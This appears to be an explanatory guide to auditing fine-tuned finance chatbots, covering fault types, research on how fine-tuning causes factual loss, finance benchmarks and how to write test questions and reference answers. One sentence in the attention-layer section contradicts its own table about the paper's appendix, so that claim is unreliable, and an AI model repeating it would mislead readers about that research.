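# Auditing fine-tuned finance chatbots for factual errors and hallucinated context

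## What a finance chatbot audit looks for

A finance chatbot answers questions about savings, tax, mortgages, pensions and investments in ordinary conversation. Some developers build one by taking a general-purpose language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and training it further on financial questions and answers. To audit the result, an auditor asks the chatbot a fixed set of questions, compares its replies with answers that financial experts have written or approved, and records which parts are wrong, how often errors occur, and how much damage they could do.

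Wrong answers about money tend to look exactly like right ones. In *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?*, written for the British consumer organisation Which?, Jenkin (2026) asked ChatGPT in March 2026 how much of a saver's money the Financial Services Compensation Scheme protects when a bank fails. ChatGPT answered £85,000, but the limit had risen from that figure to £120,000 on 1 December 2025. It had also given the old figure earlier in the test, and it gave the new one only after being told to reveal its source.

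### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the answer so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. If x is the question and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the next token is $P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, billions of numbers that training has adjusted to make text like the training data likely. No step in this process checks facts against an outside source such as a tax office, so the model can state an expired tax rate in the same tone as a current one.

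*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model, called the *base model*, on a smaller set of examples, here questions and answers about finance. The developer supplies a question with an approved answer and adjusts the model's parameters to make that answer more probable. In *Fin-Ally*, Das, Mathur and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small open model, on 1,417 financial dialogues. They then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers to make the better ones more probable relative to the worse ones. Fine-tuning changes how the model writes as well as what it states, and training on facts that the base model lacked can itself cause errors, which the next section covers.

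A developer can also adapt a chatbot without changing its parameters. The cheapest way is to place written instructions before the user's question ("answer as a pensions specialist, for UK residents"). Editing these instructions changes the next reply. The software can also search a set of documents or the web and add what it finds to the model's input, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Retrieval makes auditing easier because the auditor can compare the answer with the retrieved passage. A fine-tuned chatbot that relies only on its parameters provides no such passage, and when a tax rate changes, its developer has to retrain it or add instructions or retrieval. A product can combine fine-tuning, instructions and retrieval, so the auditor needs to know which were in use during the test.

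### The five faults

Auditors mark *claims*, the smallest parts of an answer that can be true or false by themselves. Four of the five faults occur in claims the chatbot makes, and the last is a claim it leaves out.

A *factual error* is a claim that contradicts an authoritative source valid on the date of the question. The £85,000 limit was correct in November 2025 but an error in March 2026, so every reference answer (the experts' answer to a test question) needs a date.

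*Hallucinated context* is information that a chatbot attributes to the user, the conversation or a supplied document when it came from none of them. For example, a user might ask how much they could borrow for a mortgage, give no figures, and get a reply that begins "On your salary of £50,000". The rest of the reply may follow sound lending practice and still be useless to that user. Some designs risk this error. In Fin-Ally, a second model generates guesses about the user before the chatbot replies. When a user asked about the difference between stocks and bonds, and which to consider first, the model inferred that the user wanted to buy a bond. The sample reply did not mention this guess. If it had begun "Since you want to buy a bond", an auditor would have marked it as hallucinated context.

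An *unsupported claim* is a claim about the world that the auditor finds no source for or against. For example, "Most people who open this account keep it for years" is unsupported if the bank publishes no figures. Invented products and schemes can be either unsupported claims or factual errors. *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (Theerthala, 2025) reports non-existent grant programmes in the output of the fine-tuned personal finance model Kuvera-8B. If a complete official list of grants omits the programme, the list contradicts the claim and the auditor records a factual error. Without such a list, the auditor can only record the claim as unsupported.

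An *extraneous claim* is true but not needed to answer the question. For example, a user asks for the annual allowance of an ISA, the British tax-free savings account, and the reply also describes the different types of ISA. This is the mildest of the five, though each extra claim adds a chance of error.

An *omission* is information the experts require but the chatbot left out. For example, ChatGPT suggested that Jenkin put money in a Chase account paying 4.5% but did not mention that the rate falls to 2.25% when a temporary bonus ends.

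Answers to a single question can show several kinds of fault. Das and colleagues compared three of their fine-tuned models on how a stock works when two exchanges list it. The reference answer covers greater liquidity (easier buying and selling) and arbitrage, the practice of profiting from price differences between the exchanges. Mistral-7B answered that one exchange executes trades while the other serves as a backup, which is false. Llama-3-8B gave only one sentence, about wider availability, so its fault is almost entirely omission. Gemma-2-9B gave the best answer. It covered liquidity and price differences correctly and added some unrequested remarks on why companies list abroad, but it did not mention arbitrage. Whether to count that as an omission is debatable, because the answer states that the two prices "typically converge over time", which is the effect of arbitrage. The experts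 need to write down before grading starts whether they require the word, the mechanism or only the effect.

Separating the types of fault can greatly change the reported failure rate. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama-2 model on documentation for a software library and had GPT-4 sort its test answers into three groups. About 44% were correct, 38% were correct with extra details, and 18% were wrong. The answers averaged 86 words, compared with 48 for the expected answers. The failure rate is therefore 18% if extra details are acceptable and 56% if they are not. The three groups are also too coarse for a finance audit. "Wrong" includes answers that only partly match the reference, which mixes omissions with errors. "Extra details" is defined by whether the details are relevant and unnecessary, with no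 separate check that they are true.

### Why "hallucination" will not do as a mark

The older research vocabulary comes from work on automatic summaries, which always have a source text. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) counted any part of a summary that the document did not support as a hallucination. *Intrinsic* hallucinations misrepresent something in the document, and *extrinsic* ones add something it does not contain. One of their news articles named Sadiq Khan as a likely rival in the race for London mayor. One summary called Khan a former mayor, which was an intrinsic hallucination. Another correctly dated the election to 2016, but this was extrinsic because the article did not give the year. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations from systems of the time were erroneous, though the *Survey of Hallucination in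 Natural Language Generation* (2022) acknowledged that correct ones could improve a summary.

A person asking a chatbot about pensions usually supplies no document, so *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) redefines intrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the user's input and extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the training data. It treats truth about the world separately, as factuality. These definitions are sensible for repairing a model but give odd results in an audit. If a chatbot's training data ended in mid-2025 and it still gives the £85,000 limit, it is consistent with that data and so has not hallucinated under this definition, even though the saver gets the wrong figure. An outside auditor also rarely has the base model's training data to check against.

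The invented £50,000 salary is extrinsic under the 2020 definitions because it adds something that the input does not contain. It arguably fits both categories under the definitions of Bang and colleagues, who count content "not supported by" the user's query as intrinsic and material that the input neither supports nor refutes as extrinsic. The term "hallucinated context" avoids this dispute because it refers to what the auditor compares the claim with. Factual errors can be intrinsic, extrinsic or neither, depending on what was in the input and the training data. Extraneous claims resemble extrinsic hallucinations that are true. Neither scheme covers omissions, since both classify only what the model wrote.

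Much of the disagreement arises because the standard of truth is left unstated. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summarization would call that reply a hallucination, but one who studies general question answering would not. The paper proposes specifying the reference used to check claims and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Claims that the reference cannot settle are marked "unknown", which corresponds to "unsupported" here.

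Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to restrict the word "hallucination" to confident errors, so that "I don't know" never counts as one. They examined 91 papers with the word in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four reported having done so in their own work. A finance audit needs that separation too. "I'm not sure of this year's limit, check the scheme's website" doesn't answer the question, so auditors should mark it as an omission. Fault labels also don't record what a reader does with the answer, a point *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) makes about hallucination categories generally. A hedged falsehood that a user discounts gets the same label as a flat one that a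 user acts on, so auditors rate harm separately.

### Why answers about money are hard to mark

Financial rules differ by country and change over time. In 2026 Which? put 15 common money questions to five free general-purpose chatbots, and two of them, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews, made a plain factual error by giving capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. Answers about travel insurance for people with existing medical conditions were harder to judge because the question deliberately left out the country. ChatGPT and Gemini gave look-back periods of 60 to 180 days, with ChatGPT citing US websites, while British insurers generally ask about at least the past two to five years. An auditor can avoid this ambiguity by naming the country in the question, or can leave it out on purpose and require the answer to specify where its rules apply.

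Fine-tuning data can also be skewed by country. Das and colleagues class 2,743 of the 4,006 entries in Fin-Ally's fine-tuning dialogues as relevant everywhere, 542 as specific to India, 290 to the United States and 19 to the United Kingdom. The chatbot's financial training therefore hardly covered the rules British savers would ask about.

The right advice also depends on facts about the user. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) varied only the answer to a question about risk tolerance in otherwise identical household profiles. Changing that answer moved the share of stocks that general-purpose models recommended by 10.5 to 16.3 percentage points on average, while submitting the same prompt twice moved it by 0.6 to 4.2 points. A chatbot that assumes a risk tolerance can therefore skew its advice substantially without the user knowing. Users also differ in what they disclose. In *AI Financial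 Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) had 1,000 US adults write their own prompts and found that GPT-5.2 recommended more equity for men than for women. About two-thirds of the difference in diversified stock funds came from what the men and women had written, and the rest from the model's response to a stated gender.

The best reply is sometimes a request for more information. When Which? asked how much it could borrow for a mortgage, ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked for both salary and deposit, while Gemini and Google asked only for salary. A marking scheme that rewards only figures would penalise all five. Users also get facts wrong. In another test, Which? asked how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", when the allowance is £20,000, and neither ChatGPT nor Copilot picked up the mistake. Failing to correct the mistake is an omission, and an answer that also repeats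 £25,000 as the allowance adds a factual error.

A request for investment advice can have several sound answers. Suitable advice has to reflect a client's age, income, time horizon, need for ready cash and tolerance for risk, and Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, accept that "reasonable advisors will disagree" on the exact portfolio. They varied 1,000 invented client profiles and measured which details changed the recommendations of four GPT models. Across most of the models, stated risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, and the models made little use of income. Each portfolio could look reasonable alone, so an auditor can find this weakness only by comparing answers to many related questions. For a single answer, the auditor can check the facts and the considerations that experts require, but should be slow to mark down a portfolio merely because it differs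 from the expert's own.

### The steps of an audit

1. Define the scope: the chatbot's version and tools, the country, the date and the intended users.
2. Find out how the developer fine-tuned it, and list the errors that training could have introduced.
3. Choose the test questions.
4. Have experts write a reference answer to each, with its sources and the date on which it holds.
5. Put the questions to the chatbot and to its base model, and keep every answer.
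6. Split each answer into claims, mark each claim, then list the omissions.
7. Grade open-ended answers against a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria that experts write for each question.
8. Check any judge model, a language model that grades answers, against human graders.
9. Rate the harm that each confident mistake could do.
10. Calculate the error rates, with their uncertainty, and compare the chatbot with its base model.
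11. State what the results can and cannot establish.

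## How fine-tuning introduces errors, and what to test for

A model fine-tuned on this year's tax rules may start making mistakes on questions it used to answer correctly. Experiments have found such errors after training models on facts that were new to them, sometimes on subjects unrelated to the training. Most of this evidence comes from short questions about places, people and books, so applying it to finance is partly inference.

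### Sorting facts into known and unknown

Researchers had suspected for years that training a model to state facts it had no basis for would teach it to make things up. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google model, with questions such as "Where is Paris located?", which the model had to answer from its parameters, without documents.

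They first had to establish what the model knew, which here means only that it gives the right answer when asked. They put each question to the base model with ten different sets of four worked examples, because a base model has no training in answering questions and needs to see the format. With each set they recorded the answer formed by taking the most probable token at every step, plus 16 answers drawn with some randomness. They then sorted the facts into four groups:

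- *HighlyKnown*: the most probable answer was right with all ten sets.
- *MaybeKnown*: it was right with some sets but not others.
- *WeaklyKnown*: it was never right, but at least one random draw was.
- *Unknown*: no answer was ever right.

Next they fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size but with different shares of Unknown facts, and tested it on questions that were not in the training data. The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the others. Test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the Unknown ones. At that point, removing the Unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes the model had learned the whole training set, and the Unknown examples had clearly lowered its accuracy. A model trained only on Unknown facts answered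 95.6% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly at the accuracy peak and 55.8% after 50 passes.

A simple equation fits most of their results:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here accuracy is a percentage, and k and u are the Known and Unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. If half the training set is Unknown, learning all of it lowers accuracy by about 4 points (8.3 × 0.5). Measured accuracy for such a set fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. The pattern also held, with smaller effects, for seven types of question that the training data did not cover. An auditor should therefore ask the developer how many passes the training made over the data, as well as what the data contained.

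### What the model loses as it learns

That study used a single model. In April 2026, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment on three open models and looked for the cause, in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. The training data combined 8,000 HighlyKnown facts, which taught the question format, with 8,000 Unknown facts, which were new to the model. The researchers kept other HighlyKnown facts out of training and used any fall in accuracy on them to measure what the model had lost.

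The main experiment used a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93% within the first pass or two, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. A control model trained only on known facts showed no such fall, so the new facts caused the loss, not fine-tuning itself.

| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out known facts still correct |
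|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Known facts only (control) | none in training | 95.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Low-rank adaptation (best setting) | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

The two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, lost somewhat less, ending 11 to 12 points below their controls. They lost 18 to 19 points on facts they had known less securely (the MaybeKnown group).

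The attention-only remedy leaves the feed-forward layers unchanged because they store much of the model's factual content. Feed-forward layers process each token separately, while attention layers carry information between tokens. Updating only the attention layers taught the model the question format but almost none of the new facts, and the model kept nearly all the old ones. This would suit a developer who wants to change a chatbot's tone or format but not its facts. However, according to the paper's appendix, restricting updates to the attention block is not enough and only a single matrix within it should change, which contradicts the paper's results in the table above.

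Low-rank adaptation, a popular method that trains small added matrices and uses little compute, gave only modest protection, so a developer's assurance that they used only this method should not reassure an auditor much.

*Self-distillation* allows the model to learn new facts while limiting how far its other answers move. The developer trains the model for one pass on known facts, saves a frozen copy, and continues training on all the data with a penalty for drifting from that copy:

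$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D(p_{\text{copy}}, p_{\text{model}})$$

The first term measures how badly the model predicts the training answers. The second measures how far its token probabilities have moved from those of the copy, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. With this penalty, the fall from the peak shrank from about 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Penalising changes to the parameters themselves was much less effective.

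Real training data rarely consists of isolated facts, so Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and replies. Accuracy on held-out facts peaked at 86.9% and ended at 79.5% under ordinary fine-tuning, 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training. The share of answers that a judge model rated above reference replies rose from 38.8% to 50.5%, 52.3% and 47.2% respectively, so all three methods improved the writing. The 7-point fall under ordinary fine-tuning is weaker evidence of factual loss than it appears, because the test had only 229 questions and accuracy ended 2.6 points, or about six questions, below where the model started.

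### Why similar names put old facts at risk

One possible cause of these errors is that the model runs out of room, so new facts push out old ones. Another is interference, in which learning about one thing disturbs what the model has stored about similar things. To distinguish between these causes, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model that invented places were in various countries. They gave some places realistic names such as "Bergadena", assembled from pieces of Bergamo and Pasadena, and gave others random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

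The model fully learned both the realistic names and the codes. Accuracy on real places dropped by 39 points after it learned a million realistic names, but by no more than 4 after a million codes, which is hard to explain if the model was running out of capacity. Mixing code fragments into the realistic names caused intermediate drops. With 10,000 facts, the drop shrank from 10.3 points to 7.2, 3.8 and 2.1 as the names became less like those of real cities. Replacing the real countries with invented ones or codes made little difference, so the damage came mostly from the place names rather than the answers.

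Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory:

1. The model represents each subject x as a list of numbers, a vector $k_x$. Similar names have similar vectors.
2. It scores each possible answer y as $s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x$, where W is the store of facts and $u_y$ is the vector for the answer. The highest score wins.
3. Training on a new fact changes W so that the new subject scores higher for its answer.
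4. The same change moves the scores of every old subject, in proportion to the overlap $\langle k_{\text{new}}, k_{\text{old}} \rangle$ between the two subjects' vectors.
5. The model loses an old fact when a wrong answer's score overtakes the right one.

Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore shifts its answer for Milan slightly towards Greece, while teaching it the same about a random code barely changes that answer. The account also predicts that the model will first lose facts whose correct answer is only slightly more likely than the next candidate, which fits the larger losses among MaybeKnown facts. It doesn't predict how many facts a given training run will destroy.

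Financial products seem especially prone to this problem because banks sell many accounts with nearly identical names and different rates, and tax allowances have names that differ by a word or two. If the result for place names carries over, training a chatbot on a new fixed-rate savings account would be most likely to cause errors in its answers about existing accounts with similar names. The experiments did not use financial products, so this is a prediction for auditors to test.

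### The rival account: learning to answer regardless

Another explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning data pairs every question with a confident answer, whether or not the base model had any basis for giving it. The model may therefore learn to produce an answer of the expected form every time.

Gekhman and colleagues favoured this view because the damage spread to unrelated types of question. They also replaced the answers to Unknown training examples with "I don't know". The resulting model answered 58.7% of test questions at the early stopping point and 55.6% after full training, and its accuracy on the questions it answered was 61.8% at both points. That accuracy is high partly because the model skipped hard questions, but it no longer fell with longer training, as it usually does. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises related work which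 found that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers given to unfamiliar training examples. If those answers are confidently stated percentages, the model will probably give one when a user asks about an obscure bond.

The experiment with invented places is evidence against a general tendency to guess as the explanation for lost facts. Both groups of models were trained on the same number of unknown facts, so such a tendency should have hurt both about equally. But the experiment tested only questions that the base model could reliably answer, where guessing does little harm. It could not show how guessing affects answers to questions the base model could never answer.

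*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, August 2026) provides better evidence on those questions. The researchers removed from the training answers any claim that the base model could not recall. To test each factual claim, a stronger model wrote five questions about it, and the base model answered each one twice. The claim counted as known if at least two questions drew a matching answer and no more than two drew a contradicting one. The stronger model then rewrote the training answer without the unknown claims, or replaced it with a refusal if too little remained.

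Researchers fine-tuned one copy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on 3,468 general conversations and another on rewritten versions of them, then asked each model to write 500 biographies. Training on the rewritten conversations raised the share of claims supported by evidence from 36.0% to 56.2%. On 500 other subjects, some of them financial, the share rose from 76.6% to 84.2%. But the model trained on the rewritten conversations refused 252 of the biographies instead of 4, and the total number of supported claims roughly halved. Simpler remedies helped less. Training on the base model's own answers brought no improvement, and filtering claims by the model's confidence raised the biography figure to 45.1% with almost no refusals.

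A further test varied only the mix of known and unknown claims in the training answers, keeping 302 refusals in every version:

| Known claims among factual claims in training | Supported claims in biographies | Biographies refused (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, yet only the one whose other answers stayed within its knowledge learned to refuse often. This is hard to explain by forgetting alone and fits the behavioural account well. However, the versions also differed in the average number of claims per answer (16.5 in the 100% version, against 12.6 in the 0% version), so the comparison is not fully controlled. Even so, the two accounts probably describe different faults, with interference causing errors on facts the chatbot got right before fine-tuning and learned answering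 causing it to make up answers about facts it never knew.

### What happens in finance-tuned models

The finance evidence is less controlled. In February 2026, *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues) tested 17 models on 7,500 questions about US company filings. The researchers supplied the relevant passages, so the test measured reading comprehension more than recall. Some questions concerned a single passage, some compared companies, and some followed one company over several years.

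| Model | Single filing | Comparing companies | Several years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin-R1, 7B (finance) | 57.5% | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3-8B (general) | 12.8% | 0.3% | 3.3% |
| Fino1-14B (finance) | 30.7% | 1.6% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-14B (general) | 26.4% | 1.7% | 5.7% |
| Average of 4 finance-tuned models | 23.9% | 1.3% | 4.6% |
| Average of 10 general open models | 27.4% | 6.7% | 12.0% |

On the two harder tasks, the finance-tuned models made fewer rounding, unit and calculation errors than the general open models, but they had the highest hallucination rate of any group. They most often invented attributes of a company, such as a policy or strategy. An auditor would mark these as hallucinated context, since the filing was part of the input. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training on single documents teaches models to fill familiar financial templates with guesses. This is plausible, but they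 did not test it by varying the training data.

The finance-tuned models' advantage with numbers may also come partly from failing to answer, since a response with no figures cannot contain a calculation error. When comparing companies, they gave off-topic or empty answers about 37% of the time, compared with 24% for the general open models.

Fin-R1 provides the best evidence here that finance training can help. It scored 57.5% on single filings, the highest of all 17 models. GPT-5 with web search scored 43.0%, and human experts scored 92.4%. But the gain was narrow. Fin-R1 scored only 3.3% when comparing companies, and on a 500-question sample where software had to find the passages first, its best single-filing score was 10.8%, compared with 26.2% for GPT-5. Its developers also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers it generates itself, so the result is weak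 evidence of what fine-tuning on approved answers alone can do.

In *FINCHAIN*, Xie, Orel and colleagues (2025) tested financial calculation with questions generated from templates, such as the interest on a deposit that compounds quarterly. They inspected two models' answers to the same 200 questions. GPT-5-mini got most of them right, and its errors were mainly in arithmetic or in applying a financial concept. The finance-tuned Finance-Qwen made errors on most questions. Conceptual and arithmetic errors were again the most common, but many answers also had unusable formatting or added information that was not in the question, which GPT-5-mini's answers did not do in the sample.

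Neither study can show how much of this is due to fine-tuning. GPT-5-mini differs from Finance-Qwen in developer, age and entire training, and OpenAI has not disclosed its size. The general group in Fin-RATE includes a model with 235 billion parameters, while the finance-tuned models have between 7 and 14 billion, and one of them dates from 2023. But when models of similar size are compared, the finance-tuned Fin-R1 beat the slightly larger general model Qwen3-8B on all three tasks in Fin-RATE, and the finance-tuned Fino1-14B matched or beat Qwen3-14B.

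In FinChain, finance-tuned models do not consistently score better or worse than general models of the same size. Finance-Qwen reached the right final answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for the general Qwen 2.5 Instruct model of the same size. Fin-o1, another finance-tuned model, scored 52.8%, compared with 32.7% for a general Llama model of its size. However, a general model of similar size and name may not be the base model, and only the base model shows how a particular chatbot performed before its finance training.

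### The tests this implies

**The auditor should run the base model on the same questions as the fine-tuned model.** Both should get the same instructions, documents and settings. If the base model has had no training in conversation, the auditor should first show it a few worked examples, as Gekhman and colleagues did, or its trouble with the format will look like a lack of knowledge. Asking each question several times helps separate facts the model lacks from those it recalls unreliably. The auditor should keep the full answers because fine-tuning can also change their length. The model Porwal and colleagues tested gave answers nearly twice as long as expected.

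The results then need comparing question by question, because equal totals can hide a large exchange of right answers for wrong ones. Suppose an audit of 200 questions gives these invented results:

| | Fine-tuned model right | Fine-tuned model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model right** | 120 | 30 |
| **Base model wrong** | 30 | 20 |

Both models score 75%, but the fine-tuned one gets 30 questions wrong that the original model got right. Those 30 answers are the most important to read closely, and a paired statistical test can show whether gains and losses differ by more than chance. If the developer saved earlier versions from the same training run, testing them on the same questions can show when the losses began.

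**The test should include facts the base model already knew.** The auditor can find them by asking the base model each question repeatedly before looking at the fine-tuned model's answers. The test should also include facts the base model gets right only some of the time, since accuracy fell most on these in the experiments. Some facts should closely resemble the training material, such as older accounts with names similar to the new ones', and others should come from unrelated areas of finance. Each fact must still be true on the audit date. If the base model reliably gives the old £85,000 deposit protection limit, a fine-tuned model that corrects it has improved.

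**Some questions should cover facts absent from the training data.** To identify these facts, the auditor needs access to that data or needs the developer to search it. If neither is possible, the auditor can safely use rules and products that appeared after the developer finished collecting the data, with any retrieval switched off. A few questions should be about accounts or schemes that do not exist. On both kinds of question, a chatbot that says it does not know has done better than one that supplies a plausible rate. A chatbot can also avoid errors by refusing questions it could have answered, so the auditor should mix in ordinary questions that the base model answers well and count refusals on those separately.

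## Choosing test questions and writing the expert reference answers

Comparing a chatbot with its base model shows what fine-tuning changed, but only on the questions the auditor asks. Almost any finance chatbot will look safe if the test contains only definitions, and unreliable if it contains only difficult tax questions.

### Where questions come from

The best source of test questions is the chatbot's own log, which records what people asked and how they worded it. The auditor removes names, account numbers and other identifying details, then draws questions at random. If the chatbot has not launched, the auditor can use a bank's helpdesk records or posts from a money forum instead. Forum posts over-represent harder cases, because people with simple questions tend to find the answer without posting. Helpdesk records cover only that bank's customers.

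Search data is easier to get. Josh Wilson, who ran the 2026 Which? test of five chatbots, told Rowe (*Can AI replace financial advice?*) that he chose 15 of the most searched-for personal finance questions. He also reinstalled the browser before putting them to a chatbot, so that earlier questions could not influence the answers. But popular searches tend to be about subjects that websites already cover well. The chatbots did well at explaining equity release (a way for older homeowners to take money out of their homes) and what the state pension pays, but struggled more when the answer depended on the person asking.

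Random draws also turn up few questions on subjects that are rare but expensive to get wrong. *Stratified sampling* deals with this: the auditor divides the questions into groups and draws a set number from each. For a finance chatbot, the groups should at least separate topics, levels of difficulty and countries. Difficulty here means the work needed to reach the answer, as in these examples:

| Topic | Look up one fact | Apply a rule to a person | Combine several rules or steps |
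|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | What is the ISA allowance? | Will I pay tax on £900 of interest? | I sold shares and moved abroad mid-year. What do I owe? |
| Pensions | How much is the state pension? | Can I take my pension at 56? | Should I draw on my pension or my ISA first? |
| Debt | What does APR mean? | Should I clear my credit card before saving? | Which of my four debts should I pay first? |
| Insurance | What is an excess? | Must I declare my asthma? | Is a claim worth it if my premium rises? |
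| Budgeting | What is an emergency fund? | How much rent can I afford? | Can we manage a year of parental leave? |

The mix of easy and hard questions can greatly change a chatbot's score. Khatuya, Naidu and colleagues (2025), in *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning*, had GPT-4 write short programs to answer questions from FinQA, a set of 8,281 questions about company reports. Their system correctly answered 80.6% of questions that took one calculation step, 72.6% of those that took two and 52.4% of those that took more. By changing the mix, an auditor could get almost any average between 52.4% and 80.6%.

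Each country needs its own group of questions, including a few that leave the country out, as users often do. Wilson found that answers were much better when the question mentioned the UK, so a chatbot will score too high on a test that always mentions it.

The auditor should also record what share of real users' questions falls into each group. Suppose a chatbot gets 30% of pension questions and 10% of all other questions wrong, and half the test is about pensions. Its error rate on the test is 20%. If only a tenth of real users' questions are about pensions, its error rate in actual use is 12% (0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 10).

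### Questions designed to expose a fault

Logs contain some questions that tend to cause chatbot errors, but usually too few to measure how often those errors occur. The auditor therefore deliberately adds three kinds of these questions and reports their results separately from the ordinary sample.

Some questions have a *false premise*, such as the one about investing a £25,000 ISA allowance, which ChatGPT and Copilot failed to correct. ChatGPT did better when Jenkin asked where to put a lump sum of £25,000 without calling it an allowance. It suggested putting £20,000, which it gave as the current allowance, into a cash ISA and the other £5,000 into an instant-access account. The two tests took place months apart, so the model may have changed, but the contrast suggests that a chatbot can have the right figure available and still fail to correct a user who states the wrong one. Each false-premise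 question should be paired with a version that corrects the premise, because otherwise a chatbot that disputes everything users say would score perfectly.

Others *lack a fact that the answer depends on*. Fidelity's *Four times AI tried to lead my finances astray* describes telling an AI assistant "I'm 30" and asking what to invest in. The assistant recommended building an emergency fund, paying off expensive debt and getting adequate insurance, then investing in a portfolio of 80–100% global stocks or a milder mix with bonds. It never asked what the money was for, and someone who needs it to buy a house next year should probably not hold it in stocks. A twin question that supplies the missing fact ("I won't need this for 20 years") shows whether the chatbot can answer once it has that fact, and whether it still asks for more information unnecessarily.

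The third kind of question has an *answer that changed recently*. The deposit protection limit is one example, and savings rates are a harder one because the best deal can change within a week or two. When Wilson asked for the best rates, some of the products the chatbots recommended did not exist. Some of the changes should date from before the developer collected the training data and some from after. Cancelled plans belong here too, since the training data may include months of news about a coming tax change but not the report that the government dropped it.

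### Keeping the test out of the training data

A chatbot trained on a test question and its answer can repeat the answer even if it can't handle another user's version of the question. The training data must not contain test questions paired with their reference answers, though it should contain the facts needed to answer them, such as the £20,000 ISA allowance.

If the developer trains on user logs, the auditor should set aside whole conversations before training starts. Splitting individual messages at random would put parts of the same conversation in both the training data and the test. If the chatbot has already been trained, the auditor can use questions newer than the training data or have the developer search that data for the test questions. The search should look for passages with similar meaning as well as identical wording, because fine-tuning sets often contain several rewordings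 of one question.

Publishing a test creates a risk that developers will train their chatbots on it. *FINLFQA* (Long, Hu and colleagues, 2025) released 302 of its 1,008 financial questions for development and kept the answers to the other 706 private. Researchers can send a model's output to an online platform for scoring. An auditor can also keep the answers private, but the questions still reach the developer's servers whenever the auditor tests a hosted chatbot. It's sensible to get the developer's agreement not to train on them, keep some questions in reserve and replace used ones in the next audit. If a chatbot scores much higher on old questions than on new ones of equal difficulty, that is a sign that the old ones have leaked.

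FinanceBench, which Islam, Kannappan and colleagues published in 2023, is an example of a public test that has become outdated. It has 10,231 questions about US-listed companies, with answers and supporting passages from their filings, and a sample of 150 is public. In the original experiments, GPT-4-Turbo with a document-search system answered wrongly or refused 81% of the time. By 2025, the software company Vectify AI was reporting 98.7% accuracy for its own system. Better models and search could explain most of that rise, but models trained since 2023 may also have had the public answers in their training data. FinanceBench is now mainly of historical interest because near-perfect scores cannot distinguish between good systems, and questions about company filings cover little of what savers ask.

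### What a reference answer contains

A model paragraph written by an expert is not enough to mark against, because a grader can't tell which of its sentences are essential. The reference answer should list its parts separately:

- *Required facts*: what every good answer must state, in pieces small enough to mark one by one. These later become the criteria of a weighted rubric.
- *Acceptable alternatives*: other sound recommendations, equivalent wordings, and the range within which a number counts as right.
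- *Facts to ask for*: details about the user that would change the answer, with a note on whether the chatbot must ask or may instead explain how the answer depends on them.
- *Sources*: the official page or legal text behind each required fact, with the date on which the expert read it and a saved copy.
- *Jurisdiction*: the country or region whose rules apply.
- *Expiry date*: the last day on which graders may use the reference without a new check.

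FinLFQA is a useful example of how to link each fact to its support. Every question concerns the quarterly reports of two US companies in the same industry. The reference answers average 52 words and 3.4 clauses, and each clause comes with up to three kinds of support. The *evidence* lists the paragraphs the clause relies on. The *calculation*, if there is one, is a short Python program that anyone can rerun. The *financial knowledge* lists the concepts used in the reasoning, chosen from 20 supplied with the question.

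This structure allows graders to see which part of an answer failed. Long and colleagues sampled 150 outputs from GPT-4o and sorted the errors they found:

| Type of error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Missing, redundant or invalid evidence | 25% |
| Program that would not run | 22% |
| Wrong figures, units or arithmetic | 20% |
| Outside knowledge used without a citation | 15% |
| Wrong dates, mixed-up companies, faulty reasoning, invention or poor fluency | 12% |
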